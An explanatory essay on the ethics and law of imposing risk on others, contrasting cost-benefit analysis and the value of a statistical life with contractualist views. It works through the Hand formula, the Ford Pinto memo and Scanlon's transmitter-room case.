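# Why a risk can be rational to take and unreasonable to impose on others

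## The difference between a rational risk and a reasonable one

Risk imposition is doing anything that exposes other people to a chance of harm. Driving to work imposes risk, and so does running a chemical works, flying aircraft over houses or selling medicines. Almost every useful activity endangers somebody a little, so hardly anyone proposes to ban all risk imposition. Philosophers, lawyers and economists argue about which risks people may impose on others, and on what terms. A recurring puzzle is that a company or a government can calculate, correctly, that a risky activity does more good than harm, and the people exposed to it can still have grounds to refuse it. Much of the literature calls such a risk *rational* to take and *unreasonable* to impose, giving "rational" and "reasonable" different meanings although everyday English treats them as near-synonyms.

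### The arithmetic of a risk

Expected value is the usual way to put a number on a gamble. It is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a 1 in 10 chance of winning $50, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of $5, which is the average such tickets pay over many draws. The same calculation gives expected deaths. If each of 1,000,000 people has a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying from some cause this year, the expected number of deaths is 10.

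Cost-benefit analysis extends this to whole policies. The analyst puts all gains and losses on one scale, usually money, and picks the option with the largest net total. Gregory Keating points out in *Negligent Wrongs*, a draft chapter on the law of accidents, that harm has no special standing in this method because it counts as one more kind of cost.

To enter deaths on that scale, the analyst needs an exchange rate between money and risk. The standard one is the value of a statistical life, which is the money people would trade for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. Suppose people would typically pay $100 to eliminate a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. Dividing $100 by 1/100,000 gives $10 million. This figure is a rate for small risks, not a price for which anyone has agreed to die. It equals what 100,000 such people would together pay to prevent one expected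 death. Governments routinely use such figures. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now puts the value at $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

Suppose a plant's emissions give each of 1,000,000 nearby residents a 1 in 100,000 chance of death every year. A filter would eliminate the risk but cost $150 million a year. It would prevent an expected 10 deaths a year, so at $10 million per statistical life it is worth $100 million a year. Because the filter costs $50 million more than that, a cost-benefit analyst will recommend leaving it out. The recommendation would be the same at the Transportation Department's figure of $14.2 million per statistical life, which makes the filter worth $142 million, and would change only if the figure exceeded $15 million.

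Nobody can know in advance who the ten will be. If the residents' risks are independent, the chance of a year with no deaths is about 1 in 22,000. So whoever leaves out the filter can be almost certain that the decision will kill someone, even though each resident will almost certainly survive it.

Two more terms describe what goes into the $50 million. Aggregation means adding up different people's gains and losses to decide what may be done. The analyst aggregates when she weighs a million residents' safety against the money saved. A conception of the good is a person's view of what makes a life worth living, and so of what is worth risking, and for what. For one summit, a mountaineer may accept a danger that her neighbour, who has three small children, would not accept for any sum, though neither is mistaken about the probabilities.

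### How "rational" and "reasonable" came apart

The philosopher W. M. Sibley drew the distinction in a short 1953 article, *The Rational Versus the Reasonable*, which Xavier (2025) has translated into Portuguese as *O racional versus o razoável*. Moral philosophers of the time disagreed widely about what reason requires of people, and Sibley suspected that they were using one word for two things. Some thought reason required people to maximise value, while others followed Kant in deriving a principle of fairness from it. Hume's admirers thought it was not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger.

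Sibley's example is a quarrel over money. A and B have equally good claims to a commission on a sale, but A is able to keep all of it and knowingly does so, ignoring B's protests. A has behaved selfishly, wrongly and unreasonably, but not foolishly, unless he has misjudged his own interests. For Sibley, a rational person understands her ends and, where two of them conflict, picks the one she would prefer on informed reflection. She then chooses effective means and acts on her decision. She can do this whatever her ends are, so a miser and a philanthropist can be equally rational. A reasonable person also lets the effects on others influence her decision for their own sake, and justifies her conduct by a principle that everyone concerned can argue from.

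Sibley also noticed that "reasonable" sometimes means the same as "rational" when people talk about risk. When an investment fails, people may say that the investor nonetheless ran a "reasonable" risk, meaning only that an intelligent person would have run it. This is harmless when the investor is staking his own money, but it becomes a problem when people use the word in the same sense for risks where someone else stands to lose.

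The political philosopher John Rawls took up Sibley's distinction in *Political Liberalism* (1993, expanded edition 2005) and modified it. For Rawls, reasonable people are ready to offer one another fair terms of cooperation as equals, and to keep to those terms if others do, even when they would gain by breaking them. They also accept what he called the burdens of judgment, which lead careful people to weigh evidence and values differently and so go on disagreeing without any of them being at fault. Sibley's reasonable person looks at a dispute as an impartial and sympathetic spectator would, whereas Rawls's reasonable people have to work out terms directly with one another, despite their different conceptions of the good.

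This drew on an idea in Rawls's earlier book, *A Theory of Justice* (1971), that justice does not let a larger sum of advantages for the many outweigh sacrifices imposed on a few. The underlying fact is usually called the separateness of persons: each person has one life, and a gain in one life does not make up for a loss in another. Rawls was writing about a society's basic institutions, such as its constitution and liberties. Whether the idea also applies to smokestacks and car brakes is a separate question, and the second half of Benjamin Zipursky's *Rawls in Tort Theory* (2004) gives reasons for caution about such transfers.

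In 1996 Keating applied the distinction to tort law, under which injured people claim compensation from those who wrongfully hurt them. Most claims over accidents depend on whether the defendant took "reasonable care". *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), by George Fletcher, had already described the field as a contest between those two ideals. Supporters of utility favoured a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. He wrote that liability depends on whether the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the gravity of the injury (L). For the plant, B is $150 million and P times L is $100 million, so the owner who leaves out the filter has not been negligent. Richard Posner, a founder of the economic analysis of law, read the formula this way in 1972, and according to Zipursky his reading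 became dominant among American torts professors.

In *Reasonableness and Rationality in Negligence Theory*, Keating (1996) replied that Posner and his followers had answered the wrong question. He argued that standards of rationality suit a single actor, or an association whose members share one final end. Tort law, in his view, sets terms for many free and equal persons who have different aims and want to pursue them on fair terms, so it calls for standards of reasonableness. Keating (2015) made the criticism more precise in *Must the Hand Formula Not Be Named?*, writing that the economic reading defines due care as the care one rational actor would take if all the costs and benefits fell on her. He did not object to the Hand formula itself, and noted that Hand had denied that anyone could use it as a calculus, because weighing its factors means choosing between things with no common measure.

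The word "reasonable" cannot settle this by itself. It appears throughout the law, and Zipursky observes in *Reasonableness In and Out of Negligence Law* (2015) that philosophers and economists have both used it to anchor theories they already held. *Finding Reasons for being Reasonable* (2015), an essay on Rawls, argues that by his own arguments the reasonable looks like an offshoot of the rational, and so cannot play the role he gives it. Sibley would have disputed the derivation, though he too thought that reason alone gives nobody a motive to be reasonable, and that a person acts reasonably only if she wants to. The essay's objection concerns where reasonableness gets its authority, so it does not affect the simpler observation that A served his own ends well and had no justification to offer B.

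### Two gaps between the rational and the reasonable

Rational and reasonable conduct can part in two ways, and discussions of risk often run them together.

In the first, the imposer counts only its own gains. Suppose the plant's filter instead costs $20 million a year and is still worth $100 million. If the owner has to pay for the filter but not for the deaths, and cares only about profit, it is rational to leave the filter out. The case of A and the commission has the same structure. Economists call this a negative externality, a cost that falls on people with whom the imposer has no bargain. Leaving out the filter saves $20 million but loses $100 million worth of safety, so it is as clearly wrong under cost-benefit analysis as under any theory of rights.

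The second gap between rational and reasonable risks appears when a decision-maker counts everyone's interests impartially and adds them up. If the filter again costs $150 million, the decision might fall to a conscientious official who owns no shares. Unlike A, she enters each resident's safety at full value and gives nobody's interests extra weight. She finds that leaving out the filter produces a net gain of $50 million. She may be reasonable by Sibley's test, because his spectator also disregards whose pleasures and pains are at stake, and would count a large benefit to one person in favour of an act that slightly hurts another. Sibley thought the utilitarian sum was always relevant but perhaps not sufficient, and he did not pursue the question further. If the residents have a complaint against the official, it must be about her adding up gains and losses across people, since she did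 take their interests into account.

The case of an unselfish official who imposes a risk using correct figures is much harder than that of a selfish polluter, who can be shown to behave badly without any theory. Showing that the official behaves badly takes a good deal of theory, and people who have thought about risk disagree about whether she does.

### What the sum leaves out

In a one-person version of the plant example, a woman lives alone beside a small furnace that she owns. It gives her a 1 in 100,000 chance of death each year. A filter would cost her $150, and being rid of the risk is worth $100 to her. She goes without the filter, and she is right to. Her decision is unobjectionable because the money she saves is hers to spend, the $100 is her own valuation, and she made the choice. Multiplying every figure by a million gives the plant, where the filter still costs more than being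 rid of the risk is worth. But the people at risk from the plant may not be the ones who keep the savings, set the valuation, or make the choice.

Whether the plant is comparable to the woman's case depends on who receives the money saved. If the owner gives each resident $150 a year, and each values the risk at $100, then every resident comes out $50 ahead and the plant is the woman's case repeated a million times. If the owner keeps the money, each resident is $100 worse off and the shareholders are $150 million better off. The net gain is $50 million in both cases. Keating (2025), in *Reasonableness and Risk*, calls risks reciprocal when the parties impose equal risks on one another. Drivers come close to that, since each endangers the others and each gets the use of the road. When the owner keeps the money, the residents get no such benefit in return for the risk, and they do not endanger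 the plant.

Residents may also value their safety differently. The $100 is an average, and very different populations can produce it. Suppose 900,000 residents would each pay $50 to be rid of the risk and the other 100,000 would each pay $550. The average is still $100, the filter is still worth $100 million, and the official's net gain is unchanged. But even if every resident receives $150, each person in the larger group gains $100 while each person in the smaller group loses $400 by their own valuation.

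The woman with the furnace chose her risk, but nobody asked the residents whether they accepted theirs. Even if the payments were equal and everyone valued the risk the same way, the official could say only that the residents would have agreed. That may be enough to justify imposing the risk, or it may be a poor substitute for their actual agreement.

There are three main views about when people may impose a risk on others. Defenders of cost-benefit analysis hold that a risk is justified when the total gains exceed the total losses, counting everyone impartially. Contractualists hold that an act is right if principles that no one could reasonably reject allow it, so whoever imposes a risk must be able to justify it to each person who bears it. Defenders of consent and rights hold that people have claims against being put in danger, which others may not override merely to produce a larger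 total benefit.

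## The case for weighing total costs against total benefits

People who pay for safety have less money for other things they value. W. Kip Viscusi (2015) observes in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* that if every car were as safe as a tank, fewer people would die on the roads, but cars would cost more, burn more fuel and do more damage to the environment. Hardly anyone wants such a car, so few people think precaution should be unlimited. Defenders of cost-benefit analysis think it should stop at the point where the next unit of safety would cost people more than it is worth to them.

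### The Hand formula and its marginal form

Under Learned Hand's formula, someone who omits a precaution is liable if its burden is less than the expected loss it would prevent, or B < P × L. But precautions can usually be taken in different amounts, and applying the formula to a whole package at once is misleading. Suppose a runaway barge would do $1 million of damage, and a harbour company can hire night watchmen for $20,000 a year each.

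| Watchmen | Wages per year | Chance of an accident | Expected damage | Wages plus damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 10% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 | $20,000 | 5% | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| 2 | $40,000 | 2% | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| 3 | $60,000 | 1% | $10,000 | $70,000 |

Economists apply the formula one step at a time. The third watchman costs $20,000 and prevents only $10,000 of expected damage, so they would stop at two, where the total in the last column is lowest. A court that compared three watchmen with none would approve of hiring all three, because together they cost $60,000 and prevent $90,000 of expected damage. In general, if the company spends x on precaution and the probability of an accident is then P(x), its total cost is x + P(x)L. This is lowest where −P′(x)L = 1, which means that the last dollar of precaution removes exactly one dollar of expected loss.

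In *Reasonable Precaution for the Individual* (2014), the legal scholar Dov Waisman calls this standard "efficient care". He finds it in Richard Posner's 1972 article on negligence and, in its marginal form, in a later book by Posner and William Landes. Guido Calabresi had stated the underlying aim in 1970: accident law should reduce the sum of the costs of accidents and the costs of avoiding them. Robert Cooter and Thomas Ulen, whose textbook Keating quotes in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, add the cost of administration to the sum, so a rule that prevents a few accidents may not be worth having if it requires a lot of legal work.

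### Why welfare is supposed to settle it

A harbour company has its own reasons for keeping costs down, but a judge needs another reason to care about the total cost. Posner answered that society is better off, in economic terms, accepting accidents that cost less than the precautions that would prevent them. Ronald Dworkin objected in 1980 that wealth is not a value, since being richer is good only for what it brings. Economists of law have mostly accepted this. As Keating describes their present position, courts should aim to increase wealth because doing so will increase welfare, meaning how well people's lives go.

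Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell gave the most uncompromising version of this case in *Fairness versus Welfare* (2002). They argued that laws should be judged only by their effects on people's well-being, and that anyone who gives fairness independent weight must sometimes be willing to make everybody worse off. Suppose all drivers in a town impose the same small risk on one another, and better brakes would cost each driver $150 and spare her a risk she would pay $100 to avoid. A judge who requires the brakes, reasoning that drivers owe each other more than cost-justified care, leaves every driver $50 worse off by her own reckoning.

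This argument is strong when the people who bear the costs are the same people who are made safer. It does not apply to the chemical plant in the earlier example, where the owner saves the cost of the filter while the residents bear the danger. In that case, the defender needs some way to compare one person's money with another person's risk.

### How a small risk gets a price

Analysts used to value a death at the income it cut off. On that measure, a pensioner's death costs almost nothing. In the 1960s, as Keating recounts, the economist Thomas Schelling suggested instead that people could treat the worth of a reduction in the risk of death as a "consumer choice". Nearly everyone wants to live longer and would pay something towards it. A car buyer deciding whether an extra safety device is worth its price is already making this kind of choice, and she can make it without anyone stating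 what her life is worth.

The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* names job choices and product purchases as decisions in which people weigh their own safety. Most American estimates of the value of a statistical life come from jobs. Economists compare pay in more and less deadly jobs, adjust for other differences between the workers and the jobs, and attribute the remaining gap to the risk. In Viscusi's illustration, a worker receives an extra $910 a year for a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of being killed at work. Together, 10,000 such workers receive an extra $9.1 million a year, and on average one of them is killed, so the value of a statistical life is $9.1 million. Economists can also estimate it from purchases, by looking at how much more buyers pay for a safer car.

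These willingness-to-pay figures are about ten times a worker's lost earnings, according to Viscusi, so using them instead of earnings greatly increased how much safety analysts recommend. They are also averages over people who value their safety very differently, which raises a separate dispute about whose valuation should count.

The US Department of Transportation began by valuing a statistical life at $2.5 million in 1993, according to *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (2008), and now uses $14.2 million. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has used roughly $11.7 million, according to The Daily Beast. In January 2026, the EPA stopped putting a money value on the deaths and illnesses that its clean air rules prevent by reducing ozone and fine particles, as Bloomberg Law reported in *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human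 Health* (2026). The agency said its earlier estimates were too uncertain.

An official who refuses to put a price on lives can easily end up counting them as worth nothing, which is probably the opposite of what people who dislike pricing lives want. Newsday reports that, under the previous administration, the EPA estimated that its proposed rule on fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths by 2032, and that each dollar spent on reducing the particles could bring as much as $77 in health benefits. With no money value on those deaths, the calculation still includes the companies' costs but leaves out most of the case for the rule. Viscusi, who helped the government develop its method of valuing health risks, called a zero value for lives saved "unprecedented" in an email that Planet Detroit quoted.

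### Lives that the same money could save elsewhere

Putting the same price on each life saved, whichever agency is spending the money, also helps governments save more people. Suppose one agency spends $50 million for each life it saves while another turns down a measure that would save lives at $2 million each. Moving money from the first programme to the second saves 25 people for every one it fails to save, so anyone who objects to the move has to explain to those 25 why their lives should not count.

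Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, gave a more extreme example in 1993, which Viscusi repeats. A regulation costs $100 billion and saves ten lives a year for forty years. Breyer calculated that a nation willing to pay for it should also be willing to pay an extra $48,077 for each car that is 5% less likely to kill its owner. The regulation costs $250 million per life saved, a hundred times the Transportation Department's figure at the time. If other programmes could have saved lives at the department's figure, the same money would have saved 40,000 people instead of 400.

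Keating reports the same argument about rescues. Rescuers spend almost without limit to free trapped miners, though spending the extra money on mine safety might have saved more miners. Keating does not dispute this, but he thinks people are right to attempt such rescues anyway, out of solidarity.

The strength of the argument depends on who holds the money. It is very strong for a health ministry with a fixed budget. But when a company saves $150 million by leaving out a filter, nobody has to spend that money on saving lives, and much of it will go to shareholders. The defender can then say only that the money is worth more to its recipients than the safety was to the residents. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the risk to the residents' lives saves anyone else's.

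### The Kaldor-Hicks test

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Almost no public policy qualifies, because almost every policy hurts someone, and a government that insisted on Pareto improvements would give each loser a veto. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker test. A change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never pay them.

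Leaving out the plant's $150 million filter passes the test of total costs against total benefits, because the owner could pay each of the million residents $100 for the lost safety and still keep $50 million. The objection is that owners usually keep all $150 million, and the mere possibility of payment doesn't make a resident better off. If anything, the owner's failure to pay looks worse because he could easily have afforded it.

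Hicks himself offered one answer in 1941. If a society consistently adopts policies with net gains, it will adopt many of them, and people who lose from one will gain from others. He thought that almost everyone would probably be better off in the long run. A simple model supports his view. Suppose each policy gives half the population a benefit worth $150 and costs the other half $100, with people assigned to the two halves at random each time. One policy leaves half the population worse off, but after a hundred policies the average person is $2,500 ahead, about 97 people in 100 have gained overall, and fewer than 2 in 100 have lost.

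This model depends heavily on the assumption that a coin toss decides who loses from each policy. People who live near a chemical plant often also live near the incinerator and the motorway, so their losses accumulate. Later policies can make up for a loss of money, but a person killed by the first policy gets nothing from the next ninety-nine. The defender can reply that this person also had good prospects when the policies began. Whether good prospects are enough is one of the main disagreements between defenders of cost-benefit analysis and their critics.

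Kaplow and Shavell argue instead that safety rules are the wrong way to help people who lose out. As Keating summarises their view, the tax system should redistribute wealth and other legal institutions should maximise it. They argue that any redistribution weakens people's incentive to earn, because they keep less of what they make. A court that redistributes by requiring excessive precautions weakens that incentive and also wastes money on the precautions. A legislature could achieve the same transfer through income tax without that waste.

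I think of this as a good argument against using car brakes to help the poor.

It does less for people living near the plant, because tax authorities assess income, not exposure to pollution, and a resident on an average salary will get nothing back. A government could actually compensate the residents by charging the plant and paying them the money, which would leave them with much less to complain about.

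Some economists instead give extra weight to gains and losses that fall on poorer people, for whom a dollar matters more. Waisman notes that a weighted sum still combines different people's gains and losses, so it does not answer someone who objects to adding them up.

### The Ford memo

The most notorious cost-benefit analysis of a lethal risk came from the Ford Motor Company in 1973. It concerned a design change, costing $11 per vehicle, that would reduce fuel leaks and fires. Ford's analysts estimated that the change would prevent 180 deaths by burning, 180 serious burn injuries and the loss of 2,100 vehicles. The figures appear in Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977):

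- **Cost:** 12.5 million vehicles × $11 = $137.5 million.
- **Deaths:** 180 × $200,000 = $36 million.
- **Injuries:** 180 × $67,000 = $12.06 million.
- **Vehicles:** 2,100 × $700 = $1.47 million.

The benefits come to about $49.5 million, so the change would have cost almost three times what it was worth.

The magazine published these figures alongside *Pinto Madness* (1977), an article about the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire in a rear-end collision. According to the article, the car had caused at least 500 deaths, and Ford waited eight years to make cheap improvements because its cost-benefit analysis showed they would not be profitable. A California jury awarded a boy burned in a Pinto $125 million in punitive damages, which the courts later cut to $3.5 million.

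The law professor Gary Schwartz debunked the popular story in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), and Simons summarises the main corrections in *Negligence* (1999). Ford prepared the memo in response to a proposed federal safety rule. The memo dealt with fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and covered all cars sold in the United States in a typical year, not only Pintos. Ford did not rely on the memo's figures when it decided against strengthening the Pinto's tank. Schwartz counted 27 deaths from rear-end fires in Pintos, according to WardsAuto's *My Somewhat Begrudging Apology To Ford Pinto*. None of this clears Ford of having put the tank in a vulnerable place to begin with, a question that Simons says the popular story neglects.

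Accounts differ on where the memo's $200,000 figure came from. Viscusi traces it to typical court awards, while Simons, following Schwartz, says a federal agency supplied it. Either way, it mostly measured lost income, an approach Schelling had already criticised. Viscusi considers this the memo's most serious mistake.

### The same sum with today's value

Correcting the mistake requires using a modern value of a statistical life and stating costs and benefits in dollars of the same year. American prices rose roughly sevenfold between 1973 and 2025, so the $11 part costs about $77 in 2025 dollars.

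| | Ford's figures, 1973 dollars | Revised figures, 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the change | $137.5 million | about $963 million |
| 180 deaths | $36 million | $2,556 million |
| 180 serious burn injuries | $12.06 million | about $84 million |
| 2,100 burned vehicles | $1.47 million | about $10 million |
| Total benefit | $49.5 million | about $2,650 million |

The benefits are now more than two and a half times the cost, which reverses Ford's conclusion, even though injuries are still valued at Ford's low figure. Americans were poorer in 1973 and may have been willing to pay less for safety, but Ford's conclusion would hold only if they had valued their safety at no more than about a third of today's level, after inflation. In the memo's own dollars, the change breaks even at about $689,000 per death, while $14.2 million today is equivalent to about $2 million then.

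A defender of cost-benefit analysis can therefore say that Ford's fault was calculating badly. The buyers would have agreed with the corrected calculation. Each would have paid $77 in today's money to avoid a 1 in 69,000 chance of burning to death, and avoiding that risk is worth about $204 at the current figure. Because buyers pay for the part and get most of the protection, the memo is a poor example of sacrificing some people for others. The case resembles that of the woman with the furnace, except that only Ford knew the odds.

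Many people would still object. In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) presented car accident cases to almost 500 people eligible for jury service, and they awarded punitive damages more often when the company had done a risk analysis. Cass Sunstein, whom Waisman cites, found that people tend to punish companies for relying on cost-benefit analysis even when the companies value life highly. So correcting the $200,000 figure would not have satisfied these jurors.

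Viscusi attributes much of this to hindsight. At trial, jurors compare an $11 part with a person's death, whereas the engineers had to compare it with small probabilities spread over millions of cars. But hindsight cannot be the whole explanation, because Ford's analysts had estimated the 180 deaths in advance. Jurors may object to a company foreseeing deaths and still choosing to save the money.

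Punishing companies for analysing costs and benefits can also lead to deaths. General Motors had produced studies like Ford's, and plaintiffs used them against it in court. By the time of its defective ignition switches, which led to a mass recall in 2014, the company had told its staff to avoid even the word "defect", and investigators found no sign of a systematic safety analysis. Viscusi calculated that thirteen deaths, valued at $9.1 million each, came to $118 million, while a recall would have cost about $100 million, so a competent analyst would have recommended one. Counting the fifty deaths that the company's compensation fund had accepted by early 2015 raises the total to $455 million. Viscusi suspects that fear of juries helped to create this culture, though he admits that nobody has shown that it did.

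### A complaint that no price removes

Waisman gives an example in which the objection does not depend on a mistaken figure. A city of five million people is building a bridge with 2,000 workers, none of whom live there. Safety netting would cost $10 million, or $2 per resident, and would cut the expected deaths from two to one. Each worker's risk of death would fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. If a statistical life is worth $5 million, the netting costs twice what it saves, so a comparison of totals would allow the city to leave it out. Waisman thinks many people would find this wrong, because each resident would save only $2 while each worker would lose protection worth $2,500 to him.

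At $14.2 million per life, the netting would be worth buying. Waisman anticipated this reply and pointed out that anyone can rebuild the example with a higher value. If a life is valued at $20 million and the netting costs $40 million, each of 20 million residents still pays $2, and the analyst again advises against it. A higher value changes which precautions fail the test, but some will always fail because a tiny cost per person adds up to a large total.

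The defender's best reply is to propose paying the workers instead of installing the netting. In the original example, the city could give each worker $2,500, which is what the extra safety is worth to him. That would cost $5 million, half the price of the netting, so each resident would pay $1 instead of $2 and no worker would be worse off by his own valuation. Insisting on the netting would then mean spending more money to give the workers something they value no more than the cash. But the reply works only if the city actually pays. If it merely could pay, the workers are in the same position as the plant's residents, who received no compensation even though the total benefit was larger.

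### Fried's challenge to the critics

*The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts* (2012), by the Stanford law professor Barbara Fried, responds to writers who hold that a person's right not to suffer serious harm can override the sum of costs and benefits. Fried argues that these writers have said a good deal about who should pay after a wrongful accident and very little about what makes a useful but risky act wrongful. She concludes that cost-benefit analysis is "the only game in town" for setting standards of conduct.

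Fried's argument depends on how one describes an act. She treats driving at 50 miles an hour and driving at 65 as different acts because they involve different levels of precaution, and a theorist of risk has to decide which of them to permit. Forbidding everything that might seriously harm someone would rule out nearly all activity. A theorist who instead forbids only careless or unreasonable risks needs a test of what is unreasonable, and Fried found that the tests on offer tended to look like cost-benefit analysis under another name. If the theorist requires only that injurers compensate their victims, drivers still do not know how fast they may go. Fried also regarded imposing a risk and causing a harm as the same conduct, described before and after the outcome is known.

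She conceded that officials may be unable to apply the method without bringing in their own judgments about what is worth having. But she argued that its critics need to offer an alternative, since "you cannot beat a bad candidate with no candidate", a line Waisman quotes. A critic who finds the bridge case troubling still has to say how much netting a city must buy.

Waisman and Keating both reply that rival standards exist, and Keating adds that some American safety statutes already use them. Fried's challenge did not cover procedures for reaching decisions, as opposed to formulas for calculating them. She accepted that such a procedure would be a clear alternative to cost-benefit analysis.

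## The case for terms that each person could accept

Contractualists answer Fried's demand for an alternative by asking an official to consider the people affected one at a time, rather than weigh the total gain from a risk against the total loss. The official asks whether any of them has a stronger objection to the proposed rule than anyone else has to the alternatives. The approach comes from Rawls and from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, whose book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) gave contractualism its best-known form. Keating applies it to accidents.

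### One life and many lives

Someone who has a tooth drilled accepts pain now to avoid worse pain later. This choice needs no further defence, because the person who suffers the pain also gets the benefit. Rawls thought that utilitarians extend this sort of prudence to a whole society, as though its citizens were parts of one large person. He objected in *A Theory of Justice* that this ignores the distinction between persons.

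Keating (2018), in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, finds the same extension in cost-benefit analysis. He has no objection to Schelling's car buyer, who is choosing for herself. He then imagines a man who wants the danger of climbing K2 but hates the exertion. The man fits his car with an external fuel tank, so that even a minor bump might kill him. He may be choosing well by his own standards, but he is also endangering everyone who drives near him. An economist would agree that the tank is a bad idea because it endangers other people, but she would reach that conclusion by combining their danger and his enjoyment in a single sum. Keating rejects that step, writing that populations "are not persons writ large".

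In the chemical plant case, for example, leaving out the filter produces a net gain of $50 million, but no single person is better off by that amount.

Defenders of cost-benefit analysis have a good reply, which Keating (2003) states fairly in *Pressing Precaution Beyond the Point of Cost-Justification*. They say that reasonable people weigh costs and benefits impartially, and that it is unreasonable to think your interests count for more because they are yours. An analyst who holds this view has to believe only that everyone's gains matter equally and that more of what matters is better, not that society is one big person.

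Nobody experiences the sum, so the analogy with a prudent individual fails as an argument for adding, but this does not show that adding is wrong. Nobody experiences the sum of two deaths either, yet almost everyone thinks that a rescuer who can save either two drowning swimmers or one should save the two. Contractualists still have to say what impartiality requires if it does not require adding.

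### People who want different things

Contractualists also point out that people hold different conceptions of the good, as Keating did when he contrasted reasonableness with rationality. This point may not add anything. If gains in one life cannot make up for losses in another, it may not matter whether the two people want the same things.

Suppose the residents and the shareholders all ranked a long life, a comfortable income and a quiet garden in the same order. The residents would still bear the danger and the shareholders would still get the money. Their shared preferences would not resolve the conflict, because each person wants a long life and a comfortable income for herself.

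The case is different when people share an end. If the members of an expedition all want, above everything else, that somebody should reach the summit, a climber who takes on extra danger so that the others can go ahead is giving something up for an end of his own. The leader could reasonably add up the chances and choose the plan most likely to succeed, and each climber would have a reason to go along with it. An analyst cannot treat a whole society this way, because its members have different ends.

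The fact that people rank their ends differently is less of a problem for cost-benefit analysis than contractualists sometimes suggest. The analyst does not need them to agree, since each person's willingness to pay reflects that person's own ends. She does assume that money can be used to compare valuations between people, so that $100 of income for a shareholder offsets $100 of safety for a resident. Anyone who rejects that assumption is objecting to weighing one person's gains against another's losses, and that objection would apply even if everyone wanted the same things.

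Contractualists rely more on the diversity of ends when they try to build rules of their own. A shareholder cannot justify the risk to the residents by saying that he spends his dividends on something more worthwhile than anything they do with their lives. Neither side has to accept the other's ranking, so both need reasons that count whatever a person's ends are. Rawls called the things people need for almost any plan of life "primary goods", and his list included liberties, opportunities and income. Keating adds health and physical integrity, because people need working bodies to pursue nearly anything.

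### Scanlon's test

Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society's basic institutions from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own wealth, talents or aims. He argued that they would not gamble when the stakes were so high, and would therefore protect the worst-off position instead of maximising the average.

Scanlon's theory has no veil of ignorance, so people know who they are and what they stand to lose. They look for principles that others with the same aim could also accept. On this view, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement.

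Applying this to the plant starts with a principle, such as "owners may leave out any filter that costs more than the safety is worth". The next step is to work out what life would be like under that principle, and under the alternatives, for someone in each position affected, including resident, shareholder, worker and customer. Roughly, a person can reasonably reject the principle if it burdens her more than some alternative would burden anybody else. Keating describes the positions as general standpoints, so one unusually anxious resident cannot veto a rule. Each objection must be one that a single person could make on her own behalf, so a group cannot pool its members' small objections into a large one.

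The word "reasonably" stops the test from forbidding everything. If a resident could reject every principle that left her in any danger, other people would lose the freedom to drive, farm and cook, and their objection to that would be stronger than hers to a tiny risk. As Keating argues, eliminating all risk would require eliminating all activity, and people who cannot act are no better able to pursue their ends than people who are badly injured. In a review of Keating's book for the online legal journal Jotwell, Christopher Robinette describes the result as a balance between freedom and security that gives security more weight.

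The test is also hypothetical. It concerns what people could reasonably reject and doesn't require asking them. Keating thinks this is unavoidable, because industrial activity exposes people to one another's risks whether or not they consent.

Applying the test may require assuming the answers it is meant to supply. To decide whether a resident's objection is reasonable, someone has to judge how serious her burden is, and people who disagree about the plant may well disagree about that too. Even so, under the test an owner cannot answer a resident's objection by pointing to the size of the total benefit. Keating concedes that the standard is demanding, and that perhaps none of the rules people use to regulate risk would meet it.

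### The technician in the transmitter room

Scanlon illustrated the ban on pooling with an accident at a television station. Equipment in the transmitter room has fallen on a man's arm. It has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks, though his injuries will get no worse if he waits. To free the man, Jones, the station would have to switch off the transmitter for fifteen minutes. A great many people are watching a World Cup match that has an hour left. Scanlon thought the station should free Jones at once, however many people were watching.

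Each viewer can object that she will miss a quarter of an hour of football, while Jones can object to an hour of agony. No viewer's objection is nearly as strong as his, and a bigger audience only adds more objections of the same small size. An audience of a billion has a thousand times as much enjoyment at stake as an audience of a million, but no individual viewer misses any more of the match.

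Small losses can add up to something terrible when one person bears them all. If a single viewer lost fifteen minutes a million times over, she would lose more than twenty-eight years, and her objection might well be stronger than Jones's. When a million viewers lose fifteen minutes each, the total is the same, but each of them misses only fifteen minutes of football. The viewers' losses therefore fail to add up because they are spread across many lives, not because missing football is too trivial to count.

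In Keating's version, the technician may die unless the station interrupts the broadcast for thirty minutes. Keating uses the case to criticise willingness to pay. If 50 million viewers would each pay $1 to see the broadcast without a break, they can offer $50 million, while the technician can offer only what he owns. In Keating's 2003 article the programme was *Baywatch*, but Simons (2008) notes in *Tort Negligence, Cost-Benefit Analysis and Tradeoffs* that the argument does not depend on the programme's quality.

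A defender of cost-benefit analysis can reply that this misuses the method. The value of a statistical life is a rate for small risks, and nobody should apply it to a man who is dying in front of them. The analyst could instead find out how much the technician would accept to stay where he is, and perhaps no sum would be enough.

That seems a fair answer to Keating's version, but it works less well against Scanlon's. Many people might accept an hour of severe pain for $1 million, and a billion viewers could raise ten times that by paying a cent each. If the station offered Jones the money and he accepted, he would have little to complain about. In Scanlon's story nobody offers him anything, and an analyst who compares totals would still leave him in pain.

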